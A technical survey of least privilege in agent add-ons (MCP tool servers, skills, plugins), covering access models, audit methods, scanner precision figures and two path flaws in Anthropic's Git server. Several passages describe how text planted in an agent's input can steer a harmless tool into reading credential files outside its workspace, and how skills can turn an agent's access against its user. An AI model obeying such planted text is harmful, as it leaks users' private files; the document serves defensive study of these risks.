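# Least privilege in open-source agent tool servers, skills and plugins

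## How agent add-ons get their access, and what least privilege asks

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks actions, such as opening a file or querying a database, and a host application carries them out. The host application is the program the user starts, such as a desktop chat program or a coding assistant in a terminal. It ships with a few built-in actions, and users install add-ons for others, often from developers they have never met. A tool server is a separate program that offers the agent functions to call. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that the agent loads and follows. A plugin is any other packaged add-on that supplies new tools or instructions.

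To be useful, add-ons need access to things such as files, a network connection, or a password for an online service. Least privilege is the long-standing rule in computer security that each program should have only the access its job needs. Whether an add-on meets the rule depends first on how it gets its access, which differs between a tool server on the user's own machine, a remote tool server, and a skill.

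### The Model Context Protocol

Tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which a host application discovers and calls outside tools. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024. Before MCP, connecting M applications to N tools could take M × N separate integrations, but with a shared protocol each application and each tool needs only one (Li, Wu and colleagues, *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, 2026). In 2025, the project announced that Anthropic was donating the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation (Model Context Protocol, *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation*, 2025). Revisions of the specification are named by date. The maintainers released the current one, 2026-07-28, on that day (Model Context Protocol, 2026), and the project's roadmap sets 30 March 2027 as the target for the next (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

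In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a tool is a single function with a name, a plain-language description and a schema for its inputs. The MCP architecture overview gives a weather lookup as an example. The host application gets the list of tools from each connected server, combines the lists and gives them to the model. When the model selects a tool, the host sends the call to the server that provides it and adds the result to the conversation.

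The model reaches files and databases only through the server, which acts with whatever access it has. MCP standardises the messages but has no enforced list of permissions. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentBound* that MCP leaves safety to the people who build host applications and servers.

### A local server runs as the user

The official Model Context Protocol tutorial explains how to install a file-management server in Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application. The user adds an entry to a configuration file with a command, the name of a published package, and the folders the server should work in, such as Desktop and Downloads. After a restart, Claude Desktop, the host application, runs the command. Under the launch rules in the Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the host starts the server as a subprocess, or child program, and the two exchange messages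 over the server's standard input and output streams.

The operating system normally runs a child program under the same account as its parent. The tutorial therefore warns that the server "can perform any file operations you can perform manually". The list of folders limits the agent, since the server's tools should refuse requests outside it. But the list is only text that the host application passes to the server at launch, and the server's own code has to apply it. A buggy or malicious server can open any other file in the account, because the operating system does not enforce the list.

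Under the March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, local servers should take credentials for online services from the environment, the set of named values that a program receives when it starts. WorkOS (2026), a vendor of login software, describes the same rule for the current revision. In practice, users often paste an API key (a long password for programs) into the configuration file. A local server can also read any keys that other programs have left in the user's folders, since those files belong to the user too.

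There are two different approval prompts, and they are easy to confuse. One is for starting the server. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires a host application that offers one-click installation to show the exact, complete command, state that it will run code on the machine, and wait for explicit approval. Someone who edits the configuration file by hand gives that approval by editing it. Servers can also arrive with a shared code repository. According to Anthropic's *MCP quickstart*, teammates who clone the repository and open Claude Code, the company's coding agent, are prompted to approve the server before it connects.

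The other prompt concerns individual tool calls. In the tutorial, Claude Desktop shows it before each file operation the agent requests. But a running server process can also open a file or contact an address without any tool call, and the host application then has no message to show the user. Reviewing calls is therefore a decent defence against an agent's mistakes but a weak one against a bad server.

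The same security guidance requires the consent dialog ("must") but only recommends ("should") that host applications start local servers in a sandbox with minimal default access. Bühler and colleagues find that many servers run without isolation.

### A remote server holds a token

A remote server runs on its operator's computers rather than the user's machine, under the operator's accounts, and typically serves many users at once. It cannot browse the user's home directory. It still receives whatever the agent sends it, which is why the Gnosis Research Center, a university computing group, reminds users that remote servers pass their context to a third party.

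The user grants access here through a credential. MCP recommends OAuth, a standard that lets one program act for a user at a service without learning the user's password. A browser window opens, the user signs in, and a consent page lists the requested scopes, which are named permissions such as read-only access to one repository. If the user agrees, an authorization server issues an access token, and the host application attaches it to every later request. The consent covers those scopes for as long as the token and its renewals last, regardless of the task the user had in mind when agreeing.

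Authorization is optional in MCP, and many servers skip it. The maintainers acknowledge in their November 2026 roadmap that existing servers "lean on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens". A pasted key has whatever permissions its issuer gave it, and the user sees no consent page.

A remote server usually also has its own credentials for the databases and outside services it uses. What the server can do with those credentials may differ from what the user's token permits at the server.

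### A skill borrows the agent's session

Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard that December. Li and colleagues report that the Agentic AI Foundation now looks after this standard too. The only required file in a skill is SKILL.md, which has a short header with a name and description, followed by free text addressed to the agent. In Li and colleagues' example, a skill for handling PDFs instructs the agent to run a bundled extraction script, read PDFs from the current folder and download PDFs from the network.

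Skills load in stages to save room in the model's context (the text it can process at one time). At startup, the host application adds the name and description of every installed skill to the model's instructions. When the model matches a request to a description, the agent reads the rest of SKILL.md. It opens other files or runs scripts when the text includes instructions to do so. A script's output enters the model's context, but its source code does not.

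*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes installing a skill as copying its folder to where the agent looks for skills. This starts no process and issues no token. The skill then works inside the agent's session, with the shell, files, network connection and credentials the agent already has. According to the paper, the skill adds no privileges to the session but can direct the agent, so the agent's access limits what the skill can do.

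The approval is correspondingly vague. Li and colleagues argue that the user consents to a description and whatever they read of the skill's folder, while the grant covers every action the agent can take, in all future sessions, even if someone later edits the skill. They probably overstate how much the agent does without asking. Pandey and colleagues describe an optional header field that, in at least one major agent, removes confirmation prompts for the tools it names, which implies that the agent otherwise asks. A skill's access also depends heavily on the host application. Li and colleagues report that the same SKILL.md runs inside a sandbox when a developer uses it through Anthropic's programming interface, but with the user's full privileges under Claude Code, where isolation is off unless the user turns it on.

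How a plugin gets its access depends on what it contains. One that bundles a local server starts a process, and one that bundles instructions behaves like a skill. The ChatGPT plugins that OpenAI offered in 2023 and 2024, the earliest well-known kind, were more confined than either. They ran entirely on their providers' servers, and the model could call only the operations in a published manifest.

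### How many add-ons there are

In August 2026, Kraishan harvested the whole public MCP registry, the index through which developers publish tool servers, and counted 21,643 servers (*Same Name, Different Server*, 2026). An earlier study that Kraishan cites covered 67,057 entries across six indexes, presumably with many duplicates. For skills, Pandey and colleagues collect three counts from other researchers: 15,082 in one marketplace in December 2025, 73,193 in the same marketplace a month later, and 238,180 unique skills by March 2026. The last count covers three distribution platforms plus GitHub, so comparing it with the earlier counts would not give a reliable growth rate. The first two are more comparable, if both crawls covered a similar share of the marketplace. None of these counts measures how many add-ons people use.

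### Least privilege, ambient authority and the confused deputy

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that it minimizes interactions among privileged programs, so improper uses of privilege are less likely and an investigator has fewer programs to check. They compared the principle to the military rule of "need-to-know".

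Least privilege matters for add-ons even when there is no attacker. A server without malicious code can still do as much harm as its permissions allow if it has a bug or if the agent using it misreads instructions.

Programs usually break the principle through ambient authority, which is access a program gets automatically because of who started it. When a local server opens a file, the operating system allows it because the process runs under the user's account. The server doesn't have to show that it needs the file for its job. The alternative is to give a program each thing it may use, as when a user picks a document in a file dialog and the word processor receives only that document. A skill takes ambient authority a step further, because it uses the access of an agent that already uses the user's access.

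Ambient authority also makes possible the confused deputy problem, in which someone gets a program to use its legitimate access for a person who lacks that access. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, drawing on a case at a computer time-sharing company. The company's compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could choose where the compiler put its debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler overwrote the file because it had permission to write there and no way to tell that it was acting for a user who didn't.

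Agents are natural deputies because they take direction from text while holding the user's access. Pandey and colleagues apply Hardy's term, "confused deputy", to any skill that turns the agent's access against its user. In MCP, the problem also occurs between servers. Some remote servers act as go-betweens for many host applications and present a single fixed identity to an outside service. If the service remembers that a user consented to that identity, and the go-between doesn't record which application the consent was for, an attacker's application can benefit from consent the user gave to another. To prevent this, the protocol's security guidance requires such servers to obtain consent separately for each application.

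Least privilege would have only partly protected Hardy's company. If the compiler had been allowed to write only to the statistics file, the billing records would have been safe, but a user could still have tricked it into overwriting the statistics.

### Granted, declared, needed and exercised access

To measure any of this, it helps to treat access as a set. Each element pairs an action with a thing, for instance "read this file" or "send data to this address". An add-on then has four sets:

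- G, granted: everything it could do as installed.
- D, declared: what its author states it will do.
- N, needed: what its job requires.
- E, exercised: what an observer sees it do.

Excess privilege is G minus N, the access that the add-on holds and its job does not call for.

Li and colleagues use a similar notation for skills, but they subtract the actions a skill declares from all the actions available to the agent. The result is undeclared access, which can differ a lot from excess access, because an author may declare access that the job doesn't need or fail to declare access that it does.

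Excess access is hard to measure because the access needed, N, is not written down anywhere and depends on what counts as the job. A server with twenty tools needs more access to support all twenty than a user needs for one task, so an auditor who judges the server by its full feature list will find less excess than one who judges it by the task. Both approaches are defensible, but their figures aren't comparable.

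Auditors therefore fall back on D and E, and each is flawed as evidence. Authors write declarations, and may leave things out through neglect or ask for extra to be safe. A declaration can't establish G either, unless something holds the add-on to it. Observation is firmer on one point: whatever an add-on did, it was able to do, so E always lies inside G. But a test run exercises only some features, which leaves needed access unseen, and a sloppy program may touch things it has no need for. If the add-on works at all, N lies inside G too, and the error from using E in place of N comes to

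|G − E| − |G − N| = |N − E| − |E − N|,

where the bars count elements. Needed access that the test missed inflates the estimate of excess. Needless access that the test caught shrinks it.

Suppose a user installs a local server that summarises the history of one software project. The server needs to read only the 400 files in the project folder, which include the history records. Because it runs under the user's account, it can read all 50,000 files in the home directory, including those 400. For read access alone, N has 400 elements and G has 50,000, so the excess is 49,600 files, or 99.2% of the grant.

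The account can write to these files too. If reads and writes are counted separately, G grows to 100,000 while N stays at 400, because summarising requires no writes, and the excess rises to 99.6%. The percentage hardly changes, even though write access lets the server destroy files as well as leak them. The count also doesn't measure how sensitive each file is. Of the needless files, 49,599 might be holiday photographs and the last one a private key to the user's employer's systems.

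An auditor who watches the server's reads for an afternoon might see it open 150 of the project's files, plus one settings file elsewhere in the home directory that it doesn't need. E, the set of files opened, then has 151 elements. G minus E comes to 49,849, which overstates the excess by 249 because the server left 250 needed files unopened and opened one it didn't need. That is an error of half a percent in measuring the excess, but E would make a very bad permission list, since it would lock the server out of 250 files it needs and keep the one it doesn't.

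The Gnosis Research Center advises users to restrict file servers to a specific project directory. In the invented case, if the operating system enforces that restriction, G drops to the 400 project files and there is no excess read access. If the user only names the folder in the server's launch command, the agent can reach 400 files through the server's tools, but the server process can still read all 50,000.

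## How audits measure excess privilege, and how reliable the figures are

Nobody writes down what access an add-on's job needs, so an audit of excess privilege has to use a substitute for that record. The audits of 2025 and 2026 use four designs: counting sensitive operations in code, comparing requested access with the code, testing a tool against an inferred boundary, and removing an action to see whether the task still succeeds.

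### Counting sensitive operations

The easiest method is to download the source code of many tool servers and search it for calls that open files, start other programs or contact the network. Li, Li and colleagues did this for 2,562 servers in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025). Their program parsed each code base and matched the calls it found against a list of sensitive functions. The method scales well because it doesn't require installing or starting any servers.

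Of the four sets, this comes closest to E, the exercised access, because it lists what the author's code could do in some run. It could overstate E, because some of the code may never run, or understate it, because the program skips third-party libraries, which may do much of a small server's work.

A count like this can't show excess, which is G minus N, because it measures neither G nor N. Confining the invented history-summarising server to its project folder removes all of its excess read access, but a scan of its code finds the same file operations before and after. Li and colleagues accept that servers often have legitimate reasons to read and write files, yet in their charts they list every server with such a call under a "threat". The counts make more sense as a measure of how much a permission system would have to control.

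In a much smaller audit, *MCP Server Security Audit 2026*, Cankurt (2026) examined 33 local servers with three scanners. Pattern matching produced 27 hits, but only six were genuine concerns after review. Nine came from one server that lets an agent control a web browser. The scanner flagged it for taking screenshots, running scripts and opening pages, which are the functions people install it for.

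### Comparing requested access with the code

An auditor can measure excess more closely when an add-on declares the access it requests. The auditor works out from the code what access the add-on uses, as a stand-in for N, and subtracts it from the declared access, D. If a system grants exactly what the add-on requests, D equals G and the difference is a direct estimate of excess.

This design is modelled on *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011), a study of apps for Android 2.2, which had 134 permissions. Developers listed the permissions their app requested, and users accepted the whole list or cancelled the installation. To tell which permissions an app needed, the researchers had to know which permissions each function in Android's programming interface checks. The official documentation listed these permissions for only 78 functions.

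To build the map, they modified Android to log every permission check, ran automatically generated tests against the interface, and edited tests by hand when the generator couldn't call a function properly. The tests covered 85% of the interface and found permission checks in 1,259 functions. The results also contradicted the documentation for six of the 78.

Their tool, Stowaway, then listed the functions a compiled app called, looked up the permissions those functions required, and compared them with the permissions the app requested. Stowaway computed the largest set of permissions the app might need, so in doubtful cases it tended to underestimate the excess.

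Felt and colleagues applied Stowaway to 940 apps and found that about a third requested at least one permission they didn't need. To check the tool, they reviewed 40 of the apps by hand. Stowaway had flagged 42 permissions in 18 of these apps, and three of the flags were wrong, a false positive rate of 7%. Among 795 other apps in which Stowaway could trace every relevant call, it flagged 32.7%. Reducing that figure by 7% gives 30.4%, but the 7% is an error rate for permissions rather than apps. Only one of the 18 flagged apps had no excess permissions, and using that rate instead gives 30.9%. The difference is small here, but the same mismatch matters more in the tool-server audits.

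The excess was usually small. Of the overprivileged apps, 56% had one unnecessary permission and only 6% had more than four. A headline figure of "one third overprivileged" does not show how many unnecessary permissions each app had.

The method depends heavily on the map, and all three false flags came from gaps in it. *NatiDroid* (2021) reports a much worse case, in which more than 95% of apps appeared overprivileged with each of two later maps. With either map, roughly 8,000 of the flagged permissions in third-party apps were false alarms, mostly because the maps lacked entries for internet access through native code (code compiled to run directly on the processor). Surplus entries have the opposite effect and hide excess privilege, because they make apps appear to need permissions they don't. According to the review *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges*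 (2026), PScout, a map extracted from Android's source code, links more permissions to calls because it picks up mere references to them.

Android suited this design because it enforced a fixed list of permissions. MCP has no such list, so an auditor of tool servers has to take one from another system. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MAP*, used database privileges. For 254 database servers, they compared the privileges in the setup instructions with the operations in the code, sorting both into three levels: reading data, changing data, and administering the database. They counted a server as over-provisioned when its instructions called for a higher level than its code used.

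This comparison gives decent evidence of excess privilege, provided users follow the instructions. The evidence is weakest for servers that run whatever query the agent composes. Those queries exist only at runtime and the comparison leaves them out, so such a server may look overprivileged when it isn't. The three levels can also hide excess, because a server that reads three tables passes the test even if its account can read three hundred.

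### Testing a tool against an inferred boundary

Instead of reading the code and stopping there, an auditor can run the tool. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, did so for file access with a system called MCP-FSD. A language model drafts a list of the folders a tool should need, based on the tool's description, its input fields and the server's launch settings. The system widens the list to cover other locations that the code visibly requires. It then places a fake credential file outside the boundary and makes three runs:

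1. Without a sandbox, the tool receives an input that points to the fake file. The run succeeds if the file's contents come back.
2. Inside a sandbox that enforces the boundary, the tool receives an ordinary request, which should work.
3. Inside the same sandbox, the tool receives the first input again, and the contents should not come back.

The first run observes E, and everything in E is also in G. If the boundary is right, the fake file is outside N, so the run identifies an actual member of the excess, which is stronger proof than reading code can provide. But one member doesn't show how large the excess is. A failed attempt doesn't prove that the server has no excess either, because the process may hold access that the test failed to use.

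The weak point of this method is the inferred boundary, whose accuracy Huang and colleagues say they did not measure. The second run shows only that a boundary leaves room for one ordinary request, not that it covers all of the tool's proper uses. If the boundary is too tight, the audit reports legitimate access as excess privilege. The right boundary is fairly obvious when a user has selected one code repository for a tool to work in, but much less obvious when the only hint is a tool name such as "read build log".

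This design also gives a poor estimate of how common excess privilege is, because MCP-FSD tests only the candidates that an earlier screening selected, and only on servers that start successfully.

### Removing an action and repeating the task

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about N. The system gives an agent a skill and a task, and records what the agent does. It then removes or disables one sensitive action, such as sending a report to an outside address, and repeats the task. The action was unnecessary if the second run keeps the core steps and effects that the user asked for and its result still meets the request.

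The first run records set E, and the second tests whether one member of E belongs to set N. Repeating this for each sensitive action gives an estimate of E minus N, the needless access that the agent used. This method doesn't detect access that the agent held but never used, which is probably most of the excess for a skill that inherits everything in the agent's session.

Here, N means what a single request needs, which is narrower than what the skill's whole job needs. For example, sending the report is necessary if the user asked to share it, but not if they asked for a local summary. Wu and colleagues use a language model to generate the test requests from sequences of actions they find in the skill itself. The results therefore cover plausible uses of a skill, but can't establish how often real users encounter excess privilege.

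Removing actions one at a time can overstate how many are unnecessary. If a skill reads the same data from two places, the task still succeeds when either read is removed, so both count as unnecessary, but it fails if both are removed. Some actions, such as making a backup before an edit, are also worth having even though the task succeeds without them.

Language models also judge whether the second run still satisfies the request and whether the request authorised the action. SkillScope counts an action as overprivileged if it is unnecessary or unauthorised, so some confirmed cases may be actions that the task needed but the user had not authorised. Those cases are a consent problem more than an excess in the strict sense.

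### How often scanners are right

Many of the percentages people cite come from security scanners, which search code or tool descriptions for risky patterns and issue alerts. Most scanners are closer to counting operations than to the other designs. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, July 2026) reports a large test of these scanners. Its collection, MCPZoo, contains 64,611 unique servers, more than 37,288 of which support analysis while running. AI agents turned published code into running services, diagnosing and repairing faults, and the researchers checked the services through real protocol exchanges.

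Existing scanners flagged 96.89% of the servers as risky. Chen and colleagues consider these alerts unreliable because fewer than half of the sample they checked by hand were correct, and because results were inconsistent across scanners.

Halving the 96.89% to about 48% would not give the share of servers that are risky, because precision, the share of alerts that are true, is measured per alert and not per server. If a single true alert is enough to make a server "risky", the result also depends on how many alerts each server has. At a precision of one half, a server with one alert has a 50% chance of being risky, and a server with three independent alerts has an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³). False alarms probably cluster on certain patterns, so neither figure is a good estimate.

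Results also depend on what a scanner counts as a risk. The scanner used in Schipper's *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (2026) puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. Of its 45,525 findings, 24,373 come from one code pattern of the lowest severity. A scanner that counts every finding as a risk could therefore grade the same code very differently from one that discounts minor findings. Kraishan cites two earlier studies whose rates also differ. One reports general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of 1,899 servers, and the other identifies 833 vulnerable servers among 67,057 entries, or 1.2%. Kraishan suspects that the gap may be due as much to scanner calibration as to the servers themselves.

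Alerts can remain unreliable even after a language model rechecks them. In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser analysed more than 19,000 server repositories. A first stage produced 17,558 candidate vulnerabilities, and an AI agent examined a sample of 2,287. The agent judged 438 of them real, but manual review confirmed only 93, a precision of 21.2%.

*Agent Smith in Action* (2026) reports a much better figure. People tested 150 reports from its system, SCAN-MCP, in a sandbox and confirmed 124, or 82.67%. SCAN-MCP also uses a language model to propose problems, but it then runs each proposal through fixed checks of the code's structure and data types, which may explain some of the difference. The two projects also looked for different flaws and had different standards for confirming them, so the comparison is only suggestive.

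The evidence so far concerns false alarms. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) reports on misses, using a test of two scanners on 120 purpose-built malicious servers, ten for each of twelve kinds of attack. One scanner, mcp-scan, detected four of the servers. The test servers were artificial, and mcp-scan was designed for a narrower range of problems, so its miss rate on real servers could be quite different. Still, a clean scan is weak evidence that a server is safe. Schipper adds that dashboards tend to show unexamined servers in the same green as servers that passed.

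Code scans also can't show which servers people run, or with what settings and credentials. *Exposed by Design* (2026) describes a search for live servers on the internet. Four rounds in July 2026 confirmed about 640, whereas the scanning company Censys had put the number of MCP-related endpoints above 21,000 in a May snapshot. Audits of live servers get closer to real deployments, but the sample so far is small and may be unrepresentative.

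### Correcting for false alarms

Kraishan's census, which is mainly about servers that change after publication, includes an unusually open test of its own scanner. The scanner checks the code of 14,353 servers against 31 text patterns covering eight classes of weakness. Kraishan labelled 414 items by hand, of which 294 were findings (42 from each of seven classes) and 120 were files in which the scanner had found nothing. The eighth class, hidden instructions in tool descriptions, produced no findings.

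Of the 294 findings, 165 were real, which gives a pooled precision of 0.56. The classes differ enormously:

| Class of weakness | Precision | Servers flagged | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency with no fixed version | 0.93 | 2.96% | 2.75% |
| Passing on a caller's token | 0.79 | 0.68% | 0.54% |
| Unauthenticated network exposure | 0.71 | 9.57% | 6.83% |
| Fetching unchecked addresses | 0.71 | 1.33% | 0.95% |
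| Insecure handling of secrets | 0.38 | 0.69% | 0.26% |
| Over-broad access | 0.24 | 0.88% | 0.21% |
| Command injection | 0.17 | 1.06% | 0.18% |

The scanner does well when a weakness is visible in a line or two, such as a dependency with no fixed version, but badly when the weakness depends on what the program does later. A wildcard permission, for example, matters only if nothing else in the program restricts it. Command injection, in which outside text runs as a command, occurs only if that text reaches a command shell. About three in four of the scanner's alerts for over-broad access, the class of weakness closest to least privilege, are false.

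The pooled figure of 0.56 weights each class equally because Kraishan drew the same number of findings from each. Weighting the classes by the number of servers affected raises the figure to about 0.68, since the most common class is one of the more reliable, but neither average is a good guide to any particular alert.

Kraishan's correction multiplies the share of servers that the scanner flags by the precision for that class:

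corrected share = observed share × precision.

Unauthenticated exposure means a server listens on every network connection, has its login checks switched off, or accepts requests from any website. The scanner flagged 1,373 of 14,353 servers for this, or 9.57%. In the labelled sample, 30 of 42 such findings were real, a precision of 0.71. The corrected share is 9.57% × 0.71, or about 6.8%. Because the precision is based on only 42 labels, the 95% interval for the corrected share runs from 5.4% to 7.9%.

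Kraishan describes the corrected figures as lower bounds. The correction removes false alarms but adds nothing for real cases that the scanner missed. If the scanner catches a fraction r of the real cases, the true share is

observed share × precision ÷ r,

and since r can't exceed 1, leaving out the division can only make the result too low. The mismatch between findings and servers pushes in the same direction. Kraishan measured precision on single findings, but a server with several findings has the weakness if any one of them is real.

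The true figures could be well above these bounds. In the 120 files that the scanner had passed, Kraishan found two with a real problem, a miss rate of 1.7%, and treats this as small. But the scanner found nothing in at least 244,000 of the 248,817 files it read. If the 120 are typical, the scanner missed problems in roughly 4,000 files, nearly as many as the 4,719 findings it reported. Both misses involved passing on a caller's token, a weakness the scanner reported in only 98 servers. Two cases are far too few for a proper estimate, and the interval around the miss rate runs from 0.5% to 5.9%, but even the low end would mean more than a thousand files.

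The lower bound also holds only if the precision is right, and one person did all the labelling. Kraishan used written rules for each class, shuffled the order, and counted undecidable cases as false alarms. These are sensible precautions and tend to keep precision low. But without a second rater, there is no agreement rate to report and no way to know whether someone else would have read the same code differently. If a stricter rater had accepted 24 of the 42 exposure findings instead of 30, the corrected share would be 5.5% instead of 6.8%.

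The corrected 0.21% for over-broad access covers only servers whose code contains a recognisable over-broad grant, such as a wildcard scope. It is not the share of servers with excess privilege, because it excludes a local server with no such line even if that server runs under the user's account and can read every file there.

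## Local servers that run with the user's own access

A local tool server can have excess privilege even if its code contains nothing suspicious. Unless someone sandboxes it, it can reach everything the user's account can reach from the time it starts until it exits. The approval prompt for tool calls doesn't change that access.

### What approving a call leaves open

The documentation for the official TypeScript development kit, Model Context Protocol's *MCP TypeScript SDK*, follows one call from the code editor Visual Studio Code to a server and back. With the operating system's part added, the sequence is:

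1. The host application launches the server as a child process, which keeps running between calls.
2. The model picks a tool and writes its arguments, such as the path of a file.
3. The host application shows the user the call and its arguments, and waits.
4. The user approves, and the host application sends the request to the server.
5. The development kit checks that the arguments fit the tool's input schema, then runs the author's function.
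6. The function asks the operating system to open a file, start a program or contact an address, and the operating system checks the request against the rights of the user's account.
7. The function returns its result, and the host application passes it to the model.

The user approves or refuses the call at step 3, but the operating system's access check at step 6 doesn't take that decision into account. The server could open the file named in the approved arguments, a different file, or both, and the result of the check would be the same. Refusing a call stops that one request from reaching the server, but the server process keeps running with the same access.

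Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* warns that the stdio transport, the pair of streams between the host application and a local server, "is not a sandbox". It leaves isolation to whoever deploys the server.

The consent rule for one-click installation has a similar limit. Delimarsky (2025) proposed the rule in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* because host applications could silently run commands that arrived in an installation link. The consent dialog lets a user spot a strange launch command, but an ordinary one can still start a server that reads anything in the user's account.

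A host application could also use an MCP feature called roots to tell a server which folders were relevant. The MCP specification describes roots as guidance and doesn't enforce them. *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (Van Gent, 2026) argued that few host applications supported roots and that servers could ignore them. The July 2026 revision followed this proposal and deprecated the feature. Developers are now expected to pass folders through tool arguments or server settings. The change doesn't reduce users' protection, since roots never confined a server, but auditors no longer have a standard place to look up which folder a server was meant to use.

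### What the servers' code does

In July 2025, Li and colleagues counted sensitive operations in 2,562 servers from the directory MCP Market. They found network operations in 1,438 servers (56%) and system operations, such as starting another program or changing environment variables, in 1,237 (48%). File operations appeared in 613 (24%) and memory operations in 25. A server can appear in several of these groups.

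The program matched function calls in the source code against a list. Some of the paper's tables present the results as numbers of calls, but the columns for the four kinds of operation must count servers with at least one such call, because they add up exactly to the server counts above. This also weakens the paper's claim that less popular servers behave more aggressively.

Li and colleagues' counts don't establish their conclusion that servers "frequently operate with excessive privileges", because the program doesn't check whether a server's job requires the operation. For example, they classify a blog-publishing server as a privilege escalation risk partly because it both runs Git commands and copies files, but publishing a blog from a Git repository plausibly requires both. Their better objection is that the server passes unchecked input to the Git commands, but that would be a bug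 however little access the server had.

The conclusion may well be right anyway, because the other 1,949 servers may have file access they don't need. The scan found no file operations in them, but any that runs locally without a sandbox can read the same files as the 613 servers that showed file operations. If the scan missed nothing, practically all of that access is excess. The scan certainly missed some file operations, because it skipped third-party libraries, and the study doesn't establish how people run each server. Still, the clearest excess is probably among the servers that have no use for files.

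A later Chinese study, *An Empirical Study of Privilege Usage in Large Language Model MCP Servers* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, May 2026), looked at fewer servers in more depth. The researchers collected 1,609 servers with more than 20 GitHub stars and randomly sampled 200. They located the function behind each tool, traced which other functions it called, and had a language model pick out the calls that involved privileges. People then reviewed the results, which is why the sample is small.

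The 200 servers offered 2,923 tools and made 8,148 privileged calls, an average of 40.74 per server. One server from Amazon's cloud business accounts for more than 2,000 of those calls, and the other 199 average fewer than 31 each. The definition of "privileged" is also broad. About 40% of the calls fetch public material from the internet, while only 902, or 11%, run local commands or access local files.

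The number of privileged calls a tool makes is a poor test of least privilege. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a tool should ideally make one, and take the average of 2.79 per tool as a sign that many tools break least privilege. But a tool that looks up a record and then updates it needs two privileged calls, while a tool that makes a single call to run any command the agent supplies would pass the test.

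Of the 200 servers Zhang and colleagues studied, 95 use an API token and nine use a password. Together these make up the 52% in their most quoted figure, which is stated as a share of privilege checks but is really a share of servers. For local access, the more relevant group is the 85 servers (42.5%) that have no explicit authorization of their own and rely entirely on the user approving each call. Many of these work on local files and applications. Zhang and colleagues point out that the user has only a rough description of the tool and can't judge what it will do.

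### When a tool can reach past its job

Neither study shows that a particular tool can reach a particular file that it shouldn't. Huang and colleagues look for such cases with MCP-FSD, their system for testing tools against an inferred boundary. They assume the server's code isn't malicious and the attacker controls only some text that the agent reads. That text leads the agent to pass a harmful argument to a harmless-looking tool. The server is then a confused deputy, since it uses the user's file access on the attacker's behalf.

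Their definition concerns one tool, t, in one deployment, d, which covers the server's version, its launch settings, the folder the user chose to work in and the files present at the start. B(t, d) is the set of file reads and writes that the deployment and the tool's name, description and input fields justify. Reach(t) is the set of reads and writes that an attacker could cause by steering the tool's arguments. The tool has the flaw when

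Reach(t) ⊄ B(t, d),

that is, when at least one read or write that an attacker can cause lies outside the justified boundary. Huang and colleagues call this "filesystem capability laundering".

B corresponds to the needed access, N, for a single tool. Reach(t) contains only what the tool's arguments can bring about, so it can be far smaller than the granted access, G. A tool that properly checks every path does not have the flaw, even if its process could read the whole home directory. MCP-FSD therefore checks for only the part of the excess that an outsider can use through an honest tool.

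MCP-FSD estimates B in six steps:

1. From the launch settings, it takes the working directory, any argument that names a root folder, and any environment variables that contain paths.
2. From the input schema, it takes the fields that accept a path.
3. From the source code, it takes the paths that the tool's function refers to, and whether the function reads or writes them.
4. A language model drafts a boundary from the launch settings, the path fields and the tool's description.
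5. If the draft leaves out a path found in the source code, the system widens the boundary to cover it.
6. The system splits the result into folders the tool may read and write and folders it may only read.

Without the widening step, the boundary could break the tool, for instance by cutting it off from its own libraries. But widening could also hide excess access. If an author has written a needlessly broad path into the code, the system may accept that path as part of the job. The estimate is meant to show what the job requires, but it would then partly reflect what the code does.

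### Two flaws in Anthropic's Git server

Anthropic's Git server lets an agent work with repositories, the project folders whose history Git tracks. Its git_add tool stages files, which copies their contents into the repository's records for the next saved version. Another tool displays the staged changes. For git_add, MCP-FSD inferred a boundary that lets the server read and write the user's workspace but only read the software it depends on.

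According to OSV's *GHSA-vjqx-cfc4-9h6v* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, git_add didn't check that the files it received were inside the repository, and GitPython, the library it used, didn't reliably check either. The server could therefore stage a private file from elsewhere in the user's account. The agent could then receive the file's contents, or they could leave the machine when someone published the repository's changes.

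Huang and colleagues put the unpatched version through their three test runs, each time staging a file and then asking for the staged changes:

1. With no sandbox, they requested a fake credential file outside the workspace. Its contents came back.
2. Inside a sandbox that enforced the inferred boundary, they requested an ordinary file in the workspace. Both calls worked normally.
3. Inside the same sandbox, they repeated the first request. The operating system refused it, and no part of the credential came back.

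Version 2026.1.14 fixes the flaw by staging files with Git's own command-line program, which rejects files outside the repository. An attentive user might have caught the flaw at the approval prompt, because the arguments would have included the outside file's path.

The other flaw was harder to spot that way. Most of the server's tools worked only on an existing repository, which roughly limited their reach, since a folder of private keys isn't normally a repository. But OSV's *GHSA-5cgr-j3jf-jw3v* describes a tool called git_init that could create a repository in any directory the server process could reach, and the other tools would then work there. Checking that files lie inside the repository, as git_add should have done, would not have helped, because the sensitive folder had become the repository. The server needed to check the location against the user's workspace when it created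 the repository.

The maintainers fixed this by removing git_init in version 2025.9.25, because they intend the server only for existing repositories. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025) dates the public advisory to 17 December. If the version number is a date, users who hadn't updated went almost three months without a public warning. The flaw is weaker evidence for MCP-FSD than git_add is, because Yarden Porat made the original report, and Huang and colleagues confirmed the flaw by analysing the code, without the three runs.

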